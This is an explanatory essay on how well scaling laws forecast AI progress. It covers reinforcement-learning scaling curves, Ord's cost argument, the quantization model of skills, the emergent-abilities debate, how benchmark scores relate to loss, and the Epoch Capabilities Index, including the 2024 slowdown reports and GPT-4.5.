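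For this reason, Zheng and colleagues ran ten seeds for each setting in their main experiments with game-playing agents. They averaged the middle half of the results, which reduces noise but also hides failures. If two of ten seeds failed completely, both would be in the discarded lowest quarter. The averages therefore reflect what a typical run achieves but don't measure how often runs stall.

### Extensions and disputes from 2026

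Several later studies question whether researchers can estimate the ceiling at all. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that its runs were too short to determine A well. It measures the local slope instead, which for the S-shaped curve is

change in R per unit of log C = B · (R − R₀)(A − R)/(A − R₀)

The curve rises slowly near the start and near the ceiling, and fastest halfway between them. Curves with many different ceilings can therefore fit data from the steep middle section.

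Cheng's group compared the S-shaped curve with a log-linear one, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. They fitted both curves to the first 200 training steps and forecast scores up to step 350, nearly twice the compute. Both curves fitted the early data almost equally well. After step 200, the model trained only on mathematics followed the log-linear forecast more closely, while the model trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Both forecasts were fairly reliable for mathematics and average scores, but less so for coding and planning.

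According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta reported in April 2026 that the training scores of its model Muse Spark rose log-linearly with the number of RL steps. The scores could still level off, because any short section of an S-shaped curve is nearly straight. A log-linear rise in a pass rate also has to end, since no pass rate can exceed 100%.

The experiments with games extrapolated much further. Zheng and colleagues fitted their curves to runs with 10^15 to 10^17 operations and tested them at up to 10^19. They gave each agent an Elo score, a rating based on how often it earns more reward than other agents in the same game. This score rose smoothly with compute, whereas the average reward gave poor forecasts. At 10^19 operations, agents in both games fell about 80 Elo points short of the forecast, so an agent that matched the forecast would beat the actual one about 61% of the time. The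 shortfall could be large compared with the gain. In Craftax, the fitted slope implied 224 more points for the last tenfold increase in compute, but the best score rose by only about 98.

A good choice of measure can thus make RL look more regular, but the results are less informative. An Elo score, for example, ranks agents against one another and doesn't show whether any of them can complete a given task. Zheng's team also doubts that one scaling law holds for every RL environment, because rewards and learning interact differently in different environments.

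### Ord's case that gains from RL are costly

Even if RL never stalls, it may become too expensive to continue. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues this in *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, using benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models. He estimates that RL training compute must rise 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold rise in inference compute, the compute a model uses to answer a question.

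His estimate rests largely on two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On problems from a school mathematics competition, about 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. On a logarithmic compute axis, the RL slope was about half as steep, so the same gain required about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. A later chart for o1 and its successor o3 showed the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

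Ord explains the rapid early gains by how little compute RL used at first. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once RL uses as much as pretraining, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. He expected leading companies to reach this point soon after October 2025.

He also argues that much of the apparent gain from RL comes from models reasoning for longer when they are used. In his account, the first reasoning models improved somewhat at a fixed answer length, but gained more from using about 30 times as many tokens productively. Unlike RL training, which developers pay for once, longer answers add a cost every time someone uses the model. The two sources of improvement are hard to separate, however, because the models needed RL to use the extra tokens well.

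Critics reply that better methods will reduce the cost. One estimate assumes that algorithms improve threefold and hardware 1.4-fold each year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute would take about six and a half years with no growth in spending. This assumes that RL methods will improve as fast as other algorithms have, which nobody has established. Other critics suggest that companies may already have better methods that they keep secret, a possibility that outsiders can't check.

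Another objection to Ord's ratio is that it comes from a few charts, and OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts. Khatri's results suggest that the slope can also vary greatly. One ScaleRL run had a fitted B of 1.92, which means that going from 20% to 80% of its possible gain takes only about four times as much compute. Ord's 10,000-fold figure isn't directly comparable, because it refers to test scores rather than to shares of one run's gain, but the ScaleRL result still makes a single ratio between RL and inference look doubtful.

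The same results partly support Ord's pessimism, because performance rises steeply but then levels off. To improve it further, the developer needs a larger model, longer answers or a better training recipe, and the first two also make the model more expensive to use. Ord's case is therefore stronger as a warning about cost than as a precise forecast of how much more RL can improve models.

### How far evidence from pretraining carries over

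Scaling laws for pretraining remain useful for forecasting the model that RL starts from, but they are much less useful for forecasting the finished system. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that models with similar pretraining compute can differ widely in reasoning and instruction following after further training.

RL also has a much shorter record of successful forecasts. The RL tests on language models described here extrapolated to two or three times the compute used to fit the curve, while the pretraining forecasts from Marin and OpenAI extrapolated to hundreds of times or more. Low scatter is also weaker evidence for RL, because the published curves describe recipes that remained stable, and several well-known recipes did not.

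A forecaster who expects a 5% risk of failure in pretraining therefore has no good reason to use the same figure for RL. It would help to know what share of the training problems the model still answers sometimes correctly and sometimes incorrectly, how many answers exceed the length limit, and how close the run is to its fitted ceiling. Developers seldom publish these numbers for their largest models.

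Progress can continue after a run nears its ceiling, because developers can start another run with harder problems, a better checker or a larger model. A series of S-shaped curves with rising ceilings could look like one steady trend. The pace of that trend would depend on how quickly developers find changes that raise the ceiling, which no one can predict from a single run's curve.

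## Whether capabilities rise as smoothly as loss falls

Forecasters use loss mainly to predict whether the next model will write working programs or solve harder mathematics problems. A smooth loss curve can mislead them even if it continues exactly as predicted, because a stall in one skill hardly shows in the average loss, and abilities might rise in jumps while the loss falls steadily.

### Many small jumps that add up to a smooth curve

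In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, and that it either has or lacks each one. One quantum might be a fact, and another the ability to continue a sequence of numbers.

Some skills help to predict far more tokens than others. In the model, the kth most common skill matters for a share of tokens

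p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes all the shares add up to 1. A token has loss b if the network lacks the skill for it and a lower loss a if the network has it. A network that has learned the n most common skills and no others then has an average loss of

L = a + (b − a) · (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ a + (b − a) · n^(−α) / (α · ζ(α+1))

The sum is approximately the integral of k^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity, which equals n^(−α)/α. The loss therefore follows a power law in the number of skills learned, even though the network learns each skill all at once.

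To turn this into a scaling law, Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill uses the same number of parameters. The number of skills n is then proportional to model size N, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α). For data, they assume that a network needs to see a fixed number of examples of each skill, so rare skills require more data. The excess loss then falls as D^(−α/(α+1)), where D is the number of examples.

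The measured exponent for model size on the Pythia models was 0.083. At that value, doubling the number of skills removes about 6% of the excess loss, and halving the excess loss takes roughly 4,200 times as many skills.

One experiment tested the idea on 500 versions of the sparse parity task, each with a different set of three relevant bits. Part of the input specified which version to solve, and the frequencies of the versions followed a power law. On each version, the loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped. The drops came at different times, so the average loss across versions fell smoothly. Larger networks, and networks trained on more data, also solved more versions, roughly in order of frequency.

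The results were noisier across network sizes than across amounts of data. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network's random starting parameters may influence which skills it learns. Their data experiments all used the same random seed and network size, so this effect couldn't have appeared in them.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped abruptly at a particular model size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues think this is because most tokens depend on several skills. But they had only one run per size, and they acknowledge that some of the abrupt drops could be noise. They also left the largest of the seven models out of the power-law fit because its loss was off the trend.

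"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" estimated the frequencies of real skills by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how training on each would change the parameters of the smallest Pythia model. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing number sequences. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the theory's −1.08. The paper puts the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but is a weak test of it.

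*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete, since language models typically seem to improve gradually. The quantization model is most useful for showing that a smooth average can hide abrupt changes in individual skills.

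### Skills that no amount of scale would teach

The derivation assumes that a network learns skills in order of frequency without missing any. A hypothetical example shows what happens to the scaling law if training fails on some skills.

Suppose that a random fraction q of all skills is never learned, whatever the scale. Let an excess loss of 1 stand for a network with no skills at all. For small α, a network that learns every one of the n most common skills has an excess loss of about n^(−α). With failures, the network still lacks everything beyond the nth skill, and it also lacks a fraction q of what it should have learned by then:

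excess loss ≈ n^(−α) + q · (1 − n^(−α)) = q + (1 − q) · n^(−α)

The failures add a constant q and shrink the power-law part slightly, but they leave the exponent unchanged. A researcher who fitted a scaling law to these losses would include q in the irreducible loss, and the fit would be perfect.

| Skills reached (n) | Excess loss if training learns all of them | Excess loss if training never learns 5% of skills |
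|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.466 | 0.492 |
| 1 million | 0.318 | 0.352 |
| 100 million | 0.217 | 0.256 |

The table uses α = 0.083. Someone who extrapolated the last column would correctly predict the loss of larger models. But if they predicted that each skill would appear once the model was large enough, they would be wrong for one skill in twenty.

Some failures to learn skills would still show up in the loss. With α = 0.083, the most common skill accounts for about 8% of the loss that skills can remove, so a run that missed it would have noticeably higher loss. If each run missed a different random 5% of skills, the excess loss would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.02, which is 6% of the excess loss at a million skills. Comparing repeated runs could reveal this variation, but not failures that affect the same skills every time or affect only rare skills.

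The failures could also be more common for rarer skills. If the chance of learning the kth skill falls as k^(−γ), the loss approaches a higher floor with the exponent α + γ. That is also a smooth power law, so we could not tell from its shape whether the network had learned every skill.

### Sudden abilities and the choice of score

Abrupt improvements in ability became a prominent topic in 2022, when *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei, Tay and colleagues, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that researchers could not predict such abilities by extrapolating from small models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialized coding tasks as examples. On such tasks, models perform no better than chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it.

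Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) explains that a score seems to jump if it is a high power of some steadily improving quantity and researchers test only a few models. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

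A model whose chance p of getting each token right is 50% answers 0.1% of questions correctly. At p = 70% it answers 2.8% correctly, and at p = 90% it answers 35%. A researcher who tested these three models would see two that almost always fail and then a sudden jump in performance, although p rose by 20 points each time.

Smooth scores can mislead too. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), object that a score for multiple-choice questions should measure whether a model can tell the right option from the wrong ones. One smooth alternative to accuracy is the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. With four options that are equally often correct, a model that is always certain of the first option has an average Brier score of

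0.25 · 0 + 0.75 · 2 = 1.5

A model that always gives each option a probability of 25% has a score of

0.75² + 3 · 0.25² = 0.75

A lower Brier score is better, so the second model looks twice as good, but neither model uses the question or has learned anything about the subject. A gradual improvement in the score may therefore reflect more cautious predictions instead of growing knowledge.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, maintains that some jumps in capability remain when the metric is changed, including those in modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet. *Small-Scale Experiments* also concludes that choosing the metric carefully removes only some of the irregularity. Genuine jumps would not be surprising, since small networks learn parity abruptly. A jump can also be due to the random seed, because on some tasks one group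 of runs succeeds while another fails.

Whether a jump in capability is real and whether anyone can predict it are separate questions. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) described about 100 public models using a few underlying measures of capability. Several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve in these measures, and the researchers could predict the curve from the weaker models alone. They could also predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, which take several steps, from its results on simpler benchmarks.

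The debate about scores matters less to people who use the models. A program with 90% of its tokens right may not run at all, so users see a jump even if the model improved gradually. Forecasters can use the gradual measure as an early warning if someone has worked out how it relates to complete, correct answers.

### How often benchmark results follow the loss

A falling loss could still be a good guide if the score on each task rose with it in a regular way. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked this on 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They looked for tasks that fit the formula

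y = a · exp(c · x) + b

where y is the score on the task, x is the model's loss on held-out text, and the other letters are constants fitted to the task. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, followed it closely. The other 28 fell into five groups:

| Kind of task | What happens as the loss falls | A possible cause other than a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | The score gets worse | The model imitates common human errors more faithfully |
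| Nonmonotonic | The score changes direction | The model switches between two ways of answering |
| Noisy | The score improves, with large deviations | The test has few questions or depends on their wording |
| Trendless | The score shows no clear relation to the loss | The task is too hard for every model tested |
| Breakthrough | The score stays flat and then rises steeply | The score gives no credit for partly correct answers |

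A task that a model never learns would probably appear trendless, but so would one that the model would learn at ten times the size. Trendless results therefore can't count as evidence of skill-level stalls without further tests, such as training the same model directly on the task or repeating the run with other seeds.

The classification also depends on details unrelated to the model's training. For ten of the tasks, Lourie and colleagues compared the results with those of a second research project. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, was nonmonotonic in one project but followed a clean trend in the other, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first project but not in the second, whose models covered a narrower range of losses.

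Even the text on which researchers measure the loss can change the conclusion. One comparison used models trained on two web collections, RedPajama and C4, and tested them on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. When the researchers measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models seemed to improve faster as the loss fell. When they measured it on computer code, the order reversed. A given drop in loss therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in capability when models have trained on different data. Loss tracks capability much more closely when the pretraining data is the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 result that models with equal loss then have about equal capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer.

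Part of the difficulty comes from how multiple-choice tests are scored. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) attributes the problem to scoring only the option the model gives the highest probability, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026). For example, suppose training raises the probability of the right option from 0.30 to 0.40, and that of one wrong option from 0.25 to 0.45. The loss on the right option falls from 1.20 to 0.92, but the model now gives the wrong answer. Predicting accuracy therefore also requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options, which the loss on the right option doesn't include.

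### Predicting benchmark results from compute

Some newer work leaves the loss out and predicts scores from training compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found a simple formula that works well on twelve popular benchmarks:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the accuracy, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. C is compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The formula produces an S-shaped curve when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. In a hypothetical case where α is 0.3 and the rescaled accuracy is 20% at some level of compute, it would be 0.2% with a hundredth of that compute, 4% with a tenth, 45% with ten times as much, and 67% with a hundred times as much.

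Krajewski's team ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to the smaller runs and used it to predict accuracy in larger ones, with up to 6.7 times the compute. The predictions missed by 2.0 percentage points on average. The largest average error was 5.6 points, on a test of school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, predicting the loss first and then the accuracy gave errors of about 4.5 points, while predicting accuracy directly with the formula gave errors of 1.5. The researchers attribute the difference to errors in the first step growing in the second.

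These results seem to contradict those of Lourie and colleagues, partly because the two groups chose different tasks. Krajewski's team used twelve well-established benchmarks, whereas Lourie's 46 tasks included parts of BIG-Bench, which contains many unusual puzzles. Krajewski's team also fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, which excludes the flat part of the curve. They say that predictions become reliable only above some level of compute, which differs between tasks. Models trained only on C4 stayed near chance on code and mathematics, so the team could not fit a curve for those tasks.

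Two other differences between the studies are at least as important. Krajewski and colleagues trained every model with one recipe and compared models trained on the same mixture of data, while the models tested on the 46 tasks were trained on several data collections. The two groups also define a regular trend differently. Lourie and colleagues count an S-shaped curve as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate from its flat section. Krajewski and colleagues use an S-shaped formula, which might fit some of the tasks labelled "breakthrough" well. Applying that formula to all 46 tasks would show how much of the disagreement comes from the difference in definitions.

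Research from 2026 is consistent with both findings. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* mentions a two-parameter law that fits accuracy directly when accuracy on a task is above chance, but it also mentions several papers that document failures of such forecasts. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* reports that some tasks improve steadily with scale, others level off and some get worse. Its researchers trained a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula. The researchers argue that averaging the loss over all tokens discards useful information.

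Forecasters can probably predict a model's score on a task to within a few points over a modest increase in compute if current models already score somewhat above chance. If all current models fail at the task, neither the loss curve nor the benchmark shows when improvement will start, or whether it will.

### Released models with known compute

Studies of released models cover more developers and methods, but the researchers don't control how the models were trained. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* uses about 7,000 checkpoints, mostly open models that were trained further after pretraining. For each of six benchmarks, it estimates the score that only the best 2% of models exceed at a given level of pretraining compute. At 10^24 operations, that score is 54% on the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics benchmark.

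They then tested whether the estimate from one period still held for models released in the next. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This test is lenient, because a boundary that no model exceeds would also pass. A boundary that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points across the benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve, so including compute helped modestly. On mathematics, newer models exceeded the old boundary, so developers were getting better results from the same pretraining compute.

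Among models straight from pretraining, one trained with more compute quite often scored lower than one trained with less, while the best results after further training rose more consistently. This comparison mixes model families that differ in data and design, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a training run went badly. The boundary depends on the best 2% of models, so failures below it have almost no influence on where it lies.

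### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the best-known measure of progress across developers, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch's analysis of data from 1 September 2026, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Among models that don't do this, the highest score rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

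The trend for reasoning models is nearly straight. Thirteen models set a new record, from o1-mini with 136.6 points to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, with 162.5. The fitted line gives 162.0 for Claude Fable 5's release date. Epoch extrapolates the trend to 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176.

This line's horizontal axis shows time instead of compute, so the line is not a scaling law for capabilities. Several causes of progress change together over time, and comparing pairs of models in Epoch's table helps to separate them.

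Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, scores 129.0 points. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released that December, scores 133.1. Its pretraining took less than a tenth as much compute as Llama's, assuming six operations per parameter per token and counting only the parameters DeepSeek-V3 uses for each token. It scored higher because of better algorithms, data and further training. A month later, DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1, which it built from the same pretrained network, mainly by reinforcement learning. R1 scores 139.7, so further training added more than six points without a larger pretraining run.

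The effect of scale is easier to see within one model family. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder family, the score rises with every increase in size, from 87 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 119 at 32 billion. Each doubling adds less than the one before, from about 10 points at the small end to under 3 at the large end. In Llama 2, the 34-billion-parameter model scores slightly lower (104.6) than the 13-billion-parameter model (105.6), but the 90% interval for each is more than ten points wide, so this dip is probably noise.

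Test scores can also be misleadingly high if a model's training data included the questions. *Brain in a Vat* warns that this may happen when the data is collected from the whole internet. *Prescriptive Scaling* checked frontier models' scores on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and found no clear sign that they were inflated in this way.

An index plotted against compute would be more informative, but outsiders can't make that plot for the closed frontier models of 2026 because the developers don't disclose their training compute. Epoch AI's table of models has a column for training compute, but it gives no figure even for GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a record score came from a much larger run or a better method.

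### Models that never appear in the trend

Epoch fits its line only to models that set a record, and the highest score so far can never fall. The more than one hundred other models Epoch lists since September 2024 don't affect the line. Most were not failures, since many are deliberately small and cheap. But even frequent failures wouldn't show up in the line, or in a plot of the compute frontier, as long as some developer succeeded every few months. Epoch's 90% interval also describes the next model that sets a record, so it doesn't include the chance that a given run fails to set one.

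Epoch's table leaves out models that companies never release. In April 2025, Meta announced a very large model, Llama 4 Behemoth, while it was still in training. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had delayed its release because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Behemoth is not in the table, but a smaller model from the same family, Llama 4 Maverick, scores 133, about 12 points below the trend at its release. Nobody outside Meta knows whether Behemoth's loss was higher than predicted.

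The omission can also make progress look slower than it is, because companies may have stronger models they haven't released. For example, the AI evaluation organization METR assessed Anthropic and got a higher figure for progress on Anthropic's own version of the index than Anthropic had published, according to a summary on the website Globaia. The figure was higher mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

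### The slowdown reports and GPT-4.5

In November 2024, several news outlets reported that large training runs had disappointed their developers. According to The Information, some OpenAI employees found that the company's next model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointment at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

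Such reports can describe two different events. Suppose the scaling law predicts a loss of 1.95 for a large run. If the run ends at 2.00, it did worse than predicted, possibly because it stalled. If it ends at 1.95 but people notice little improvement, the training went as planned and people expected too much of the model. The second outcome is quite likely when developers expect a dramatic change, because scaling curves are so shallow. The reports gave neither predicted nor measured losses, so readers can't tell from them which happened.

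OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and described it as its largest model so far. It scored 137.6 on Epoch's index, compared with 135.6 on the trend line for models without long reasoning. The line was fitted to data that include GPT-4.5, and the 90% interval for the model's score runs from 134.9 to 139.4, so GPT-4.5 was probably on trend or slightly above it. It was about 11 points ahead of the original GPT-4, which had been 13 points ahead of the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

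The model still disappointed many users, perhaps because OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had reached 142.7 points two months earlier, according to the same table. GPT-4.5 was also expensive, at $75 per million input tokens, thirty times the price of OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. In April 2025, OpenAI released the much cheaper GPT-4.1, which scores practically the same, and announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for developers.

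OpenAI has not published a predicted or final loss for GPT-4.5. In an April 2025 discussion, members of the training team said they had set out to make a model ten times smarter than GPT-4 and felt they had done so in terms of effective compute. This is the developer's own judgement, but together with the index it is consistent with a run that met its forecast and produced a less useful model than people had hoped. There is no public evidence that GPT-4.5 got stuck in training.

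### The sceptics and the models that followed

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, had questioned whether capabilities must improve as loss falls before these reports appeared. In their June 2024 essay *AI scaling myths*, they argued that scaling laws describe only how well a model predicts text, while users care about what it can do, and that no comparable law guarantees new abilities will keep appearing. They also expected a shortage of training data and commercial pressure towards smaller models to limit scaling.

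In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, from December 2024, they and Benedikt Ströbl argued that it was premature to declare scaling dead, as others had recently done. They also criticized how readily people accepted industry leaders' changing claims. They expected that letting models reason for longer would bring quick gains on problems with clear right answers, such as mathematics and programming, and smaller gains elsewhere.

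AI systems have kept improving since the news of late 2024, and benchmark results do not show a slowdown. GPT-5 scored 12 points more than GPT-4.5 within half a year, and Claude Fable 5 scored 25 points more within sixteen months. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* that the new model solved 98% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

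This doesn't settle the narrower question that Narayanan and Kapoor raised. Much of the improvement came with reasoning models, whose developers added reinforcement learning and longer answers to pretraining, and the pretraining loss curve predicted neither. Pretraining still matters, since OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, though it doesn't say how much each contributed. The models released since 2024 therefore show that developers kept finding ways to improve their systems, but they can't show how much of that improvement a forecaster could have predicted from a scaling law.
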